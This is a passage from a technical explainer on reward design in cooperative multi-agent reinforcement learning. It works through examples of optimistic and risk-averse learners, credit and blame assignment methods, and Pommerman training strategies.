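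*UneVEn* changes which joint actions the agents experience. It trains them simultaneously on the real task and on related tasks that weight the parts of the reward differently, for example by punishing lone attempts less. Policies that already work on an easier task then choose some of the actions on the real one. If this raises how often each hunter attempts a catch from 10% to 50%, even an unweighted sum favors catching, because the hunters see enough joint catches. The paper reports that the method solved hunting tasks on which other leading methods failed.

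### Changing the reward during training

*CURO* trains agents on a series of easier versions of the reward before the full task. It carries over the learned values and some of the stored experience, so the agents can already coordinate when they begin the full task. The paper reports that this let QMIX overcome severe relative overgeneralization.

The order in which agents learn to coordinate and face penalties matters because they tend to keep doing what they have learned. In the penalty game, agents that learn to choose A together before a penalty of −25 is introduced have no reason to stop once it is.

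However, a first stage without any harm penalty can teach the wrong habit. Suppose the shot down the corridor reaches the enemy even if it hits the teammate on the way. The teammate is in the line of fire half the time if it wanders and one time in twenty if it keeps clear. Keeping clear lowers the team's reward by 0.1 but avoids an average of 0.45 hits when the agent fires. With no penalty for hits, the teammate gains nothing by keeping clear and learns to wander. If the designer then adds a penalty of 4, each shot lowers the team's reward by 1 on average, and the agent may simply stop firing. A starting penalty of more than 0.1/0.45, or about 0.22, would teach the teammate to keep clear from the beginning.

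### When optimism hides real danger

All the optimistic methods assume that bad results come mainly from teammates that will improve. An agent can't tell from a single friendly hit whether its teammate was exploring or the shot would have been dangerous anyway. The table shows the value different learners assign to firing in the shooting example, where the team's reward is 1 for a clear shot, -2 for a friendly hit and 0 for holding fire.

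| How the agent learns | Teammate in the way 1 time in 20 | Teammate in the way half the time |
|---|---|---|
| From the average | 0.85 | −0.5 |
| Hysteretic, β/α = 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.5 |
| From the best result only | 1 | 1 |

In the right-hand column, a hysteretic agent keeps firing even though each shot lowers the team's reward by 0.5 on average. This may help if the teammate is still learning, because the teammate has a reason to stay out of the way only if the agent fires. But if the teammate has no room to move, the agent keeps hitting it.

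When choosing whether to fire, a hysteretic learner treats a loss of h as if it were (β/α)h. With a ratio of 0.2, it counts a friendly hit that loses the team 2 as a loss of only 0.4, even if the designer has set the harm penalty correctly. It therefore fires whenever the chance of a clear shot exceeds 29% instead of 67%. Over 1,000 chances, with every probability of a clear shot equally likely, it hits its teammate 255 times and the team has a net loss of 51. An agent that weighed hits correctly would hit its teammate 56 times and gain the team 167.

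Lenient learning has the advantage here because it eventually goes back to learning from average results. But it ignores most bad results early in training, when agents hit each other most often, which makes it a poor fit for physical robots. An agent that rarely meets a certain danger may also keep a high temperature for it, and so keep ignoring most of its bad results, long after training seems complete.

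### Guarding against a partner's deviations

An agent can also be pessimistic and assume that its partner will do somewhat worse than usual. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to tasks with a shared reward and a private cost of effort in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*. They are concerned that agents trained together often fail with new partners, partly because one has learned to let the other do the work.

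Let x be the agent's strategy and y its partner's, each a set of probabilities for the available actions. A strategically risk-averse agent values x at

min over p of [U(x, p) + KL(p, y)/κ],

where U is its ordinary expected reward, including its private cost. The minimum describes an imaginary adversary that replaces the partner's strategy y with a worse one, p. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far p departs from y, and the adversary pays for this distance. The number κ sets the degree of risk aversion (the paper writes it as τ). Near zero, departures are so expensive that the agent effectively uses the average. As κ grows, the agent prepares for the worst its partner could do.

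The same value is easier to calculate as −(1/κ) ln E[e^(−κu)], where u is the agent's reward for each action the partner might take and E is the average over those actions. In the shooting example, suppose the teammate steps into the line of fire one time in twenty by its own choice. Firing is worth 0.85 on average, but 0.33 at κ = 1 and −0.53 at κ = 2, so the more cautious agent does not fire.

This caution applies only to the partner's choices. If one shot in twenty hit the teammate because the weapon scattered, the adversary could not make that worse, and the agent would average over those outcomes as usual. Strategic risk aversion therefore doesn't replace a harm penalty for dangers due to chance.

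In this setting, every agent values its strategy in this way and also receives a small bonus ε for keeping its actions random. A risk-averse quantal response equilibrium is then a set of strategies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own strategy. When κ and ε are both near zero, it becomes the ordinary Nash equilibrium.

### Why caution reduces free-riding

Qu and colleagues illustrate the effect with two agents that each receive a reward of 1 if at least one of them works, minus 0.4 for an agent that works. An agent that works therefore gets 0.6 whatever its partner does. If the partner works 95% of the time, staying idle is worth 0.95 on average, so an ordinary agent stays idle. At κ = 5, staying idle is worth only 0.58, less than the 0.6 from working, so the agent works too.

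This requires the randomness bonus. If the partner were certain to work, any departure would carry an infinite penalty for the adversary, and idleness would have a value of 1 at every κ. The bonus keeps a small chance of failure in every strategy, so risk aversion has an effect.

The paper's theorem covers symmetric one-shot games with two agents and a finite number of actions. It measures free-riding as the difference between the two agents' expected costs of effort, and shows that this difference can't exceed δ in any equilibrium once κ exceeds C/δ², where C depends on the game and on ε. Quadrupling κ therefore halves the upper limit on free-riding. The proof shows that as κ grows, both agents approach the same cautious strategy, and so their expected costs become equal. The theorem doesn't guarantee that either agent works, because two agents that both do nothing also have equal costs.

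A second theorem covers games where agents choose a continuous level of effort and the shared reward is a quadratic function of their total effort. In these games, the expected shared reward always rises with κ, as long as κ is small enough for the equilibrium to exist. In the paper's example, two robots push an object towards a target at distance 1. They share a loss of half the squared remaining distance, and each also incurs a loss of half the square of its own force.

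The paper prints the average force per robot as 1/(3 − κε), but its general formula gives 1/(3 − κε/2), which also agrees with the theorem. With ε = 1, each robot pushes with a force of 0.33 at κ = 0, 0.4 at κ = 1 and almost 0.5 as κ approaches 2. Over the same values of κ, each robot's reward after costs, leaving out the constant effect of randomness, rises from −0.111 to −0.1 and then falls toward −0.125. Moderate caution therefore offsets the incentive to leave the pushing to the other robot. Additive sharing with ρ = 1 would also make ordinary robots push with a force of 0.4, because each would count its partner's rewards and costs as well as its own.

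### Results with unfamiliar partners

To train larger agents, Qu and colleagues give each one an adversary network that acts in place of its partner. The adversary learns to lower the agent's reward while staying close to the real partner's current policy, and the agent learns to earn high reward despite this. They compare this method, SRPO, with IPPO, which trains each agent independently with a standard policy-gradient algorithm. Both methods used the same amount of experience.

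In a 5 by 5 kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, two agents share a reward of 1 for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot. Each agent loses 0.2 for a move and 2 for a collision. The researchers trained 30 pairs with each method and then tested agents with partners from other pairs. Under IPPO, one agent in each pair always learned to stand still while the other carried the onions, and two idle agents from different pairs achieved little together. Under SRPO, both agents worked. They got higher rewards than IPPO agents even with their training partners, and did about as well with partners from other pairs. Free-riding disappeared above a certain κ, and SRPO's advantage held across values of κ that differed by orders of magnitude.

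Caution had more of a downside in Tag, where two agents chase a third. SRPO agents did slightly worse than IPPO agents with the partner and runner they had trained with, but much better with new ones. In a small four-player version of the card game Hanabi, SRPO agents' scores also fell less with unfamiliar partners. Giving IPPO agents a larger bonus for randomness, which earlier work had found helpful in Hanabi, didn't produce reliable cooperation in the kitchen or in Tag.

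The researchers also tested SRPO on pairs of small language models that solved school mathematics problems over three rounds of debate. They trained four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and tested all six pairings of different models. SRPO raised the share of problems that both models answered correctly from 71.1% to 84.8% in one pairing, and by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points in the others. When the trained models were paired with an untrained model from another family, their own accuracy rose by 1.6 to 8.4 points.

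These results all show gains, but the size of each gain is uncertain. With the same 4-billion-parameter partner, a 0.5-billion-parameter model reached a joint accuracy of 87.3%, while a 3-billion-parameter model reached only 73.2%, so something other than the training method also had a large effect. The debates also didn't penalize individual agents for effort, so they test robustness to a partner's mistakes more than they test free-riding.

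### Choosing between optimism and caution

Optimism suits agents that will train and work together, in an environment where chance plays little part and mistakes during training do no damage. The firemen with fixed rewards meet these conditions. Where chance matters, agents need to go back to judging actions by their average reward before training ends, as lenient learners do. Otherwise they will still overestimate risky actions when they are deployed.

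Strategic risk aversion suits an agent that will meet partners it didn't train with, provided it can do something useful without relying on them. In the kitchen, an agent can carry the onions itself if its partner might not. Similarly, a robot among unfamiliar robots could slow down at a crossing instead of relying on the others to give way.

When success requires both agents to act, the same caution can undo cooperation they have already learned. For example, two agents in the penalty game may have learned to choose A together for a reward of 10, with a penalty of −25 and 10% exploration. A is worth 8.5 on average. At κ = 0.2, the small chance that the partner picks C lowers A's value to −8.2, while the safe action B is worth about 0.06. Both agents would abandon the best joint action and choose B, the same action ordinary learners settle on because of relative overgeneralization.

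## Dividing credit and blame within a team

Suppose that in one step of a battle, agent A destroys an enemy, which adds 1 to the team's reward, and agent B shoots its teammate C, which subtracts 2. Under a shared reward, all three agents receive the total of −1, so A is punished for a good action.

Over many steps, the average shared reward is still higher when A fires. If B hits C in half of all steps, whatever A does, the team averages 0 when A fires and −1 when it doesn't. But B's hits change the reward by 2, so A needs about 18 tries of each action before the difference of 1 is three times its standard error. If ten pairs of teammates make such mistakes independently, A needs about 180 tries of each action. With credit assignment, the agents can learn from much less experience.

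### Difference rewards and the Shapley value

Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed rewards that compare the team's result with the result it would have had if one agent had acted differently. An agent's difference reward is

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ),

where G is the team's result, a is the joint action, a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions and cᵢ is a default action for agent i. Let the default be to stay clear of the fight. Without A's shot, the team would have scored −2 instead of −1, so A receives +1. If B had stayed clear, the team would have scored +1, so B receives −2. C also receives −2, because B's shot would have hit nobody if C had stayed clear.

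The subtracted term uses the default action in place of agent i's own, so when agent i switches actions, its difference reward changes by exactly as much as the team's result. In a single step, agents therefore have the same incentives as under full sharing, but B's mistake no longer lowers A's reward.

The three rewards add up to −3, although the team scored −1, because B and C each bear the whole loss of 2, which either of them could have prevented.

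In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a division in which the shares sum to the team's total. To calculate it, we imagine the agents joining the fight one at a time, while those still waiting stay clear. Each agent's Shapley value is the change in the total when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. A adds 1 in every order. The loss of 2 occurs when the second of B and C joins. Each of them is second in half of the orders, so each receives −1.

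| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Difference reward, default "stay clear" | 1 | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| Difference reward, default "hold fire and stay put" | 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley value, default "stay clear" | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The Shapley value splits the harm, which weakens the incentive to avoid it. Suppose B's shot also destroys an enemy worth 1.5. The shot changes the team's result by 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which is also B's difference reward. But B's Shapley value, which counts only half the harm, is 1.5 − 1 = +0.5, so B learns to fire. An attack that harms one teammate earns a positive reward whenever the gain g exceeds half the harm, h/2. The threshold is the same under additive sharing with ρ = 1/2. Holmström's workers face the same difficulty when they divide their whole output among themselves.

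The Shapley value also takes more computation than difference rewards. A team of 25 has over 33 million possible subsets, and an exact calculation needs the result for each. Difference rewards need only 26 results, one for what happened and one for each agent switched to its default.

### Should the victim pay?

The table shows that C's blame depends on the default. If C's default is to stay where it is, the shot hits it either way and its difference reward is 0. If the default is to be absent from the game, a victim always shares the blame, because nobody can hit a teammate that isn't there. (*PRIMAL*'s test for blocked paths, which removes one agent from the map, is a rough version of this.)

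But the default doesn't change C's incentive within the step, because moving away is better by 2 under either one. With "stay clear" as the default, C receives −2 for standing in the line of fire and 0 for moving away. With "stay put", it receives 0 for standing there and +2 for moving away.

Over several steps, the second default can teach C a useless habit of moving in and out of B's line of fire. If B fires every other step, C can enter the line of fire while B is reloading and leave just before the next shot, earning 2 each time for avoiding a hit that it had made possible. A designer can prevent this by choosing a default that doesn't depend on where the agent has put itself, or by comparing whole episodes instead of single steps. Comparing whole episodes usually requires a simulator that can replay the battle with the default in place.

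Whether C should lose reward for being hit depends on who can prevent the hit and how much preventing it would hurt the team's performance. If C can see B and easily step aside, the reward should give C a reason to do so, as one version of the air-combat reward did for the victim. If C can't see B or has no room to move, the penalty mostly adds noise to C's reward, though C may learn to avoid such places.

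The exact amount of blame matters more when designers use it for something besides learning, such as choosing which robots to retrain. They would retrain B and C under one default, but only B under the other.

### How learning algorithms estimate each agent's part

Difference rewards require someone to know what the team would have scored under the default. COMA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2018), estimates this with a central critic, and uses the agent's own usual behavior as the default. An action's advantage is

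Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ | oᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ)),

where oᵢ is the agent's observation and the sum runs over all its possible actions a′ᵢ. The others' actions stay fixed.

Suppose A and B are both firing, and the team scores −1 if C stands in the line of fire and +1 if it doesn't. If C stands there half the time, the average score is 0, so standing there has an advantage of −1 and moving away has an advantage of +1. If C stands there 90% of the time, the average drops to −0.8 and the advantages become −0.2 and +1.8. A habitual mistake seems less blameworthy, but the difference between the two actions is still 2. Subtracting the average also doesn't change the expected update, so C can't gain by stepping in and out of danger. However, the method depends on the critic correctly predicting the results of actions that an agent rarely takes.

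Value decomposition divides credit without estimating what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. VDN represents the team's value as a sum of one number per agent. This sum can separate A's contribution from the others' because A's shot adds 1 whatever they do. But the friendly hit requires both B to fire and C to be in the way, so VDN has to split the loss between their two actions.

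How the best-fitting sum divides the loss depends on how often B fires and how often C is in the way. If each happens half the time, the sum subtracts 1 for firing and 1 for being in the way, the same split as the Shapley value. If B still fires half the time but C is in the way only one time in twenty, the sum subtracts 0.1 for firing and still subtracts 1 for being in the way. Firing then looks almost harmless, and C gets most of the blame on the rare occasions when it is in the way.

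Researchers disagree on whether this counts as credit assignment. Sheikh and Bölöni write that value-decomposition methods don't address the problem, while Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, say they address it implicitly. These methods give each agent its own number to improve, but nothing ensures that it equals the agent's contribution.

### Blame for harm that several robots cause together

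Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, consider robots that do little or no harm alone but cause harm together. For example, several warehouse robots carrying large shelves through a narrow corridor at once keep human workers out, though a single robot doesn't. The robots' tasks are otherwise independent, so each can plan its own route without considering the others.

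Their method, RECON, starts from these separate plans. A central program that knows the harm calculates a joint penalty R(s) for each combined state s. If the total exceeds a tolerance, the program divides the penalty among the robots, and each robot plans again with its own part included. The program asks by how much each robot could have reduced the penalty:

bᵢ = ½ [R* + ε + R(s) − min R(s′)]

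Bᵢ = R(s) × bᵢ / (b₁ + … + bₙ)

Bᵢ is robot i's blame, and the blame of all the robots adds up to the joint penalty. R* is the largest possible joint penalty, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The minimum covers reachable states s′ that differ from s only in harm-related features that robot i controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries.

In effect, the default is the best the robot could have done. Who could have done better depends on which features the designer chooses. In the battle example, suppose the joint penalty for the friendly hit and R* are both 2. If both firing and position count as harm-related features, B and C could each have reduced the penalty to 0, while A could have changed nothing. Then b is 1 for A and 2 for B and C, so A receives a penalty of 0.4 and B and C receive 0.8 each. If only firing counts, B receives a penalty of 1 and A and C receive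 0.5 each.

A is therefore penalized for a hit it had nothing to do with. The R* in the formula keeps blame from becoming negative, but it also gives every robot a minimum share. When the harm is small, this minimum makes the shares nearly equal. With a joint penalty of 0.2 and R* still at 2, A's penalty is 0.063, and B and C each get 0.069. Robots that did their best are penalized less, as Rustagi and Saisubramanian intend, but sometimes only slightly.

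Making individual penalties add up to the full penalty has an advantage when each additional robot adds less harm. In the experiments, the penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of robots involved, because an eleventh robot in a blocked corridor hardly makes the blockage worse. Suppose ten robots cause a penalty of ln(10 + 1) = 2.40. Removing any one of them lowers it by only 0.10, so difference rewards would penalize the ten robots by less than 1 in total. RECON penalizes each of them by 0.24, for a total of 2.40.

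Each robot then adds its blame to its own model, as a penalty for the local state it was in. This lets robots plan separately again, but a local state doesn't include what the others are doing, so a robot may be penalized for carrying a large shelf through a corridor even when it would be alone there. The penalties also reflect only the original plans, so two robots that both avoid one corridor may meet in another. To deal with this, the researchers trained a model to predict penalties in new situations from features such as shelf size and the presence of a corridor. One version also learned from the alternative states used to calculate blame.

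With RECON, each robot picks the least harmful action among those that are good enough for its task, so it won't abandon the task out of caution. Some harm remains when no harmless action is good enough. Putting the task first makes sense when the harm is inconvenience in a corridor, but a designer who cares more about injuries than deliveries would have to put avoiding harm first or allow a larger loss on the task.

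The researchers tested RECON in three simulated settings, with five layouts each. Underwater robots carried chemical samples past coral, kitchen robots had to keep ingredients away from garbage bins, and warehouse robots moved shelves. In teams of 25, the researchers let between 10% and 100% of the robots plan again, starting with the most blamed. Having a limited part of the team plan again was enough to reduce the harm considerably. When half of the robots planned again, RECON led to less harm than competing methods for every team size. With 100 robots, RECON took 12.4 minutes in the warehouse and 205 minutes in the kitchen, while difference rewards took 10.0 and 174 minutes.

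They also ran the coral task on two real robots in a layout where some harm was unavoidable. The robots were in harmful states 40.3% of the time with their original plans, 38.9% with difference rewards and 10.3% with RECON. The improvement may not come from the blame formula alone, because this version of RECON included the model that predicts penalties in new situations. The version of difference rewards used for comparison also had a different default. As printed, it compares the penalty with the highest one the robot could have caused, not the lowest.

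### Individual and shared rewards in larger teams

If noise from teammates makes a shared reward hard to learn from, individual rewards should help most in large teams. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (Li and Li, 2026) compares shared and individual rewards for teams of drones. The drones carry out tasks at scattered points, such as inspecting wind turbines, and return before their batteries run out. Each task takes one to five steps of work, which several drones can divide. There are as many drones as tasks, and each drone learns with its own network.

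The drones' individual reward is close to a difference reward. Within each step, the drones act one after another, and each receives the total progress its own action caused. If two drones reach the last step of a task together, the first to act gets 1 and the second gets 0. Difference rewards would give both 0, since either could have finished alone, and the Shapley value would give each 0.5. A drone also receives a bonus for its remaining battery if the mission succeeds, and a penalty if the tasks are finished but it can't get home.

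On a 5 by 5 grid with two to ten tasks, shared and individual rewards led to similar success rates, close to 100% with ten tasks. Drones with individual rewards finished in fewer steps, by a large margin at six and eight tasks and a smaller one at ten. Li and Li suggest that drones come across tasks more often when there are more tasks, so even a shared reward gives them enough to learn from.

The difference was much larger on bigger grids. As the grid grew from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8, the researchers increased the number of drones from 10 to 26 to keep the density of tasks the same. Success stayed close to 100% with individual rewards but dropped sharply with the shared reward, and missions with the shared reward took nearly the maximum of 600 steps.

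Because team size and distance grew together, the experiment can't show which of them made the shared reward fail. If teammates' contributions vary independently, going from 10 drones to 26 multiplies the noise by about 2.8 (25 teammates instead of 9), which makes learning slower but not impossible. The researchers also chose the exploration settings in tests with the individual reward, which may have disadvantaged the shared reward. They attribute the failure to unclear credit but did not count idle drones, so missions may have failed because some drones became idle or because all of them learned poorly. The simulated drones avoid collisions automatically, so the study tests credit for useful work rather than blame for harm.

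In *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (Dolan, Aloor and colleagues, 2025), three simulated satellites fly past obstacles to separate goals, each acting at its own intervals. A satellite receives a reward for approaching and reaching its goal and a penalty for colliding. The researchers tested four versions of this reward.

| Reward for reaching the goal | Who shares rewards | Collisions per satellite | Episodes in which all reach their goals |
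|---|---|---|---|
| 5 for every step at the goal | All | 4.7 | 16% |
| 5 once, then 0.5 per step | All | 1.6 | 45% |
| 5 once | All | 1.21 | 41% |
| 5 once | Those acting in the same step | 0.45 | 97% |

In the first version, one agent's success can make another's mistake harder to notice. When two satellites are resting at their goals, the third receives 10 in every step, even if it has just hit something. Its collision penalty still counts.

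The last two versions differ only in which satellites share rewards. Restricting sharing to satellites that act in the same step reduced collisions by more than half and more than doubled the success rate. Dolan and colleagues explain that with full sharing, a satellite's reward could reflect another satellite's earlier action. Satellites learn only from steps in which they act, so the restriction also means that a drifting satellite isn't penalized for the step in which another one hits it. The experiment included no purely individual reward, so it can't show whether the remaining sharing helped.

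### Learning from both kinds of reward

Individual rewards give clear credit, but they can conflict with the team's goal. *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a task called Attack. Three agents earn a team reward of 20 if they all reach a small landmark at once. Their individual rewards encourage them to approach the landmark and avoid collisions. But each agent is five times as large as the landmark, so they can't all reach it without colliding.

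Agents trained only on individual rewards approached the landmark, but made fewer successful attacks as they learned to avoid each other. Agents trained only on the team reward never learned to attack, because they almost never reached the landmark together by chance. Two methods that trained one policy on both rewards did well at first, then got worse as the conflict between the rewards grew.

The researchers' own method, IRAT, gives each agent two policies. The individual policy learns from individual rewards and chooses the actions during training. The team policy learns from the team reward, using the experience the individual policy collects. Early in training, an additional term pulls the team policy towards the individual policy, so it picks up basic skills quickly. Later, a similar term pulls the individual policy towards the team policy, so the agents collect experience more useful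 to the team. After training, the agents use only the team policy. In Attack, IRAT achieved much higher team rewards than any other method and produced more collisions, as the task requires.

Keeping two policies avoids choosing how much an individual reward counts in the final behavior, but it can also remove a harm penalty the designer wanted to keep. If the collisions in Attack damaged the robots and the team reward didn't include this damage, IRAT would train them to accept it. A penalty for real damage therefore has to be part of the team reward.

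Sheikh and Bölöni's bodyguards keep a single policy but have separate critics for the two rewards. In a simulated shopping mall, the average team return was −7.59 with MADDPG, −6.27 with the simplest version of their method, which adds only the separate critics, and −4.87 after further changes to the team critic and the sampling of experience. This suggests that the separate critics accounted for about half of the improvement. The separate critics alone improved the return for keeping a proper distance proportionally more, from −1.44 to −0.30.

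### Asking a language model who helped

Writing a good reward for each agent by hand takes work, so Lin and colleagues use a language model's judgments instead. They show the model the situation before and after an agent's action, from that agent's point of view, and ask whether the action helped the team. A small network learns to score situations so that its scores agree with these answers. The agent's reward is the score after its action minus the score before it, or 0 if the agent stood still.

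If the model gives inconsistent answers about a pair of situations, the scores move closer together and the reward approaches 0. Asking the same question several times therefore makes the method less sensitive to errors. In a test on a task with two switches, using artificial answers that were correct 80% of the time, four answers per pair were enough for agents to learn the best behavior.

In that task, two agents have to press two switches to open a door, ideally one each. Both receive a reward of 1 whenever either agent presses a switch. Lin and colleagues point out that if one agent learns to press the switches first, the other may stay idle while its partner presses both. Staying idle would be a failure of learning, since both agents lose reward for every additional step. The researchers don't measure how often this happens.

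Agents given rewards based on GPT-4o's answers learned the two-switch task within 250,000 steps, faster than agents trained on the team reward, on hand-written individual rewards or with value decomposition. A small version of Llama 3.1 made too many errors to train a useful policy on that task. In a third task, where five pistons push a ball, GPT-4o reasoned poorly about the physics, and agents learned more slowly with its answers than with Llama's. These models are now old, and each result averages only three training runs. Agents using value decomposition also learned much faster after a few hundred thousand more steps, so the comparison mainly concerns learning speed.

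The wording of the question affects how the model judges harm. The researchers ask the model to assume that the teammate will take the best action for the team, so that agents don't adapt to a partner's mistakes. If B fires down a corridor, the model would assume that C steps aside and might approve the shot. This optimism helps agents learn to coordinate, but it hides the danger to a teammate that can't move.

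### When a plain team reward is enough

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (2022), Yu, Velu and colleagues challenged the assumption, made in much of this research, that agents need some method of dividing credit. They tested proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Trained on a team reward, with a critic that could see more than the individual agents, PPO did about as well in StarCraft battles as leading value-decomposition methods.

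The battle example shows how this is possible. Suppose A fires half the time and B fires at C 90% of the time. The critic predicts a team score of 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3. When both fire, the team scores −1, which is 0.3 above the prediction, so the update makes both shots more likely, including the one that hits C. When B fires and A doesn't, the team scores −2, which is 0.7 below the prediction. On average, B's shot has an advantage of −0.2, the same as COMA would give it, but PPO's individual estimates are noisier.

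A football experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much this noise can slow learning. Four players trained for 50 million steps to score against a scripted team, with a team reward of 1 per goal. PPO trained on the team reward alone eventually scored as many goals as IRAT, and more than PPO trained on the sum of team and individual rewards. But IRAT averaged six goals per game within 5 million steps, while every other method needed at least 20 million.

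A designer with a fast simulator, a small team of agents and frequent rewards may need only PPO. Dividing credit helps more when teams are large, when rewards are rare, or when agents learn on physical robots, where more training can mean more real collisions. The StarCraft result provides little evidence about blame for friendly fire, because agents in those battles can aim attacks only at enemies.

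## Shared rewards when teams train against each other

An over-cautious team only misses rewards in a purely cooperative task, but it can also lose when it plays against another team, because the opponents may use the time to attack. If the opponents are weak or tend to destroy themselves, however, a team can win by avoiding them, and training then rewards passivity.

Suppose a team receives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and t for a tie in a game where bombs are the only weapon. The table uses invented percentages to compare never placing a bomb with placing bombs unskillfully.

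| Opponents | The team's play | Wins | Losses | Ties | Average reward at t = 0 | Average reward at t = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often kill themselves | No bombs | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Often kill themselves | Bombs | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Careful, never attack | No bombs | 5% | 0% | 95% | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| Careful, never attack | Bombs | 20% | 30% | 50% | −0.10 | −0.60 |
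| Attack well | No bombs | 5% | 60% | 35% | −0.55 | −0.90 |
| Attack well | Bombs | 20% | 45% | 35% | −0.25 | −0.60 |

The team does better without bombs against self-destructive opponents, at either value of t, and better with bombs against skilled attackers. Against careful opponents that never attack, whether bombs help depends on t. At t = −1 a tie is no better than a loss, so the average reward is twice the chance of winning, minus 1. How ties are scored also affects how bad the additional draws in the air-combat experiment were.

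Self-play, in which a team trains against current or earlier copies of itself, can also keep a team passive. If two equal teams fight, each wins half of its matches and averages 0, which is also what hiding earns at t = 0. At t = −1, hiding earns each team −1, so both would do better by fighting. But a team that hasn't yet learned to fight may only destroy itself by trying.

### Bombs in Pommerman

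*Pommerman* (Resnick, Eldridge and colleagues, 2018) presents a research version of the video game Bomberman. In the team version, two pairs of agents start in the corners of an 11 by 11 board, with teammates in opposite corners. At each step, an agent moves one cell, waits or places a bomb. The bomb explodes ten steps later, and its blast spreads along the row and column. The blast destroys wooden walls, sets off other bombs and kills any agent it reaches, including the one that placed the bomb and its teammate. A team wins when both opponents are dead. If both teams still have a member after 800 steps, the match is a tie.

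Agents need bombs to get out of their corners, because wooden walls block the paths between the corners. Some walls hide items that give an agent more bombs, a longer blast or the ability to kick bombs across the board.

An untrained agent places a bomb and then moves at random, so it often dies in the blast. Resnick and colleagues note that placing bombs is therefore highly correlated with losing, and that agents can learn never to place one. In their early tests against SimpleAgent, the scripted player included with the game, deep Q-learning and PPO failed to learn the game unless they had very large batches of experience and additional rewards.

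The failure resembles relative overgeneralization, except that the action's value depends on the agent's own later moves rather than a teammate's. Placing a bomb is good if the agent then takes cover, but it looks bad on average until the agent learns to take cover. Discounting makes this worse. With a discount factor of 0.99, a death ten steps after placing the bomb keeps 90% of its weight, while a win 300 steps later keeps only 5%.

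Training against SimpleAgent also rewards passivity, because SimpleAgent sometimes kills itself. Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019) report in *Skynet* that an agent can easily learn to beat it without placing any bombs. The agent blocks SimpleAgent diagonally, so that SimpleAgent gets stuck next to its own bomb. This trick doesn't work against other kinds of opponents.

### A shared win for a suicidal or idle member

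Both members of a Pommerman team normally receive the same reward at the end of a match. Gao and colleagues describe two ways this can mislead the learner. An agent may kill one opponent and then itself, leaving its teammate to kill the other opponent. Both teammates receive the reward for winning, which can reinforce the suicidal behavior. Alternatively, one agent may kill both opponents while its teammate stays in a corner, and the shared reward can reinforce the teammate's idleness.

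Neither agent has an incentive to behave this way if it lowers the team's chance of winning. Suppose a team wins 70% of its matches when both members survive the opening and 50% when one of them blows itself up early, with no ties. The early death lowers the average reward from 0.4 to 0. But the team still wins half of the matches with an early suicide, so the difference reaches three times its standard error only after about 100 matches of each kind. A separate penalty for the agent's own death would appear in every match where it dies.

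However, the shared result does give an agent a reason to die if its death is part of an exchange that helps the team win.

Designers can't easily penalize the agent responsible for a death, because the environment doesn't report whose bomb caused it, and agents can kick bombs and set off each other's. Gao and colleagues suggest changing the environment to record who placed and who kicked each bomb. They also mention difference rewards, which nobody had yet tried in this game, as a possible remedy.

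### Skynet's rewards and action filter

Gao and colleagues entered their team, Skynet, in a Pommerman competition at the 2018 NeurIPS conference. During training, its agents earn 0.5 when an enemy dies and lose 0.5 when their teammate dies. An agent that has died receives only 0.5 at the end if its team wins, and a tie is worth 0. Agents also earn between 0.001 and 0.02 for picking up items and for entering cells they haven't visited recently.

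These rewards make suicide less attractive but do little about idleness, because an agent earns 0.5 for an enemy's death even if its teammate caused it alone. The penalty for a teammate's death is also the same whether the agent caused it or was on the other side of the board. An agent whose bomb kills one enemy and its own teammate earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, apart from any effect on the game's result. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't clearly separate the agents' contributions.

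Skynet uses a filter as well as rewards. The filter blocks an agent from moving into flames or into places it can't escape. It also stops the agent from placing a bomb when its distance to its teammate, counted in horizontal and vertical steps, is less than their combined blast strength. Each agent starts with a blast strength of 2, so at first the rule applies when the teammate is within three steps.

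The ban becomes much broader as agents collect items. If both agents have a strength of 4, one in the middle of the board cannot place a bomb when its teammate is in any of 96 of the other 120 cells. Many of those cells are outside the bomb's row and column or behind walls. The margin makes some sense because the teammate can move during the ten steps before the explosion, but the filter also blocks many safe bombs. Because agents can't bomb near a teammate, they also get little practice in judging when doing so is dangerous.

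The researchers trained Skynet against opponents that never move, then against opponents that move at random and dodge explosions but never place bombs. This prevents Skynet from winning through enemy suicides. However, it also means that the only bombs on the board are Skynet's, so a Skynet team that places none can't lose. Ties are worth 0, so such a team only misses the rewards that come with winning.

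Skynet won about 70% of training matches against the motionless opponents but never reached 20% against the moving ones, and nearly all the other matches ended in ties. It came second among the learning agents in the competition. The researchers didn't train versions without the filter or the additional rewards, so the result doesn't show how much either contributed.

### Navocado's staged training

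The best learning agent in that competition was Navocado. *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman* (Peng, Pang and colleagues, 2018) describes its four stages of training. In the first two, a single agent trained with SimpleAgent as its teammate. The agent learned to hide from explosions, and then to blast walls after the researchers added a reward for picking up items. In the third stage, a learning agent replaced SimpleAgent, and the two trained together but could not kick bombs. Matches became longer as the agents got better at escaping. When the researchers allowed kicking in the fourth stage, the agents attacked more, and the average match shortened from about 500 steps to 400.

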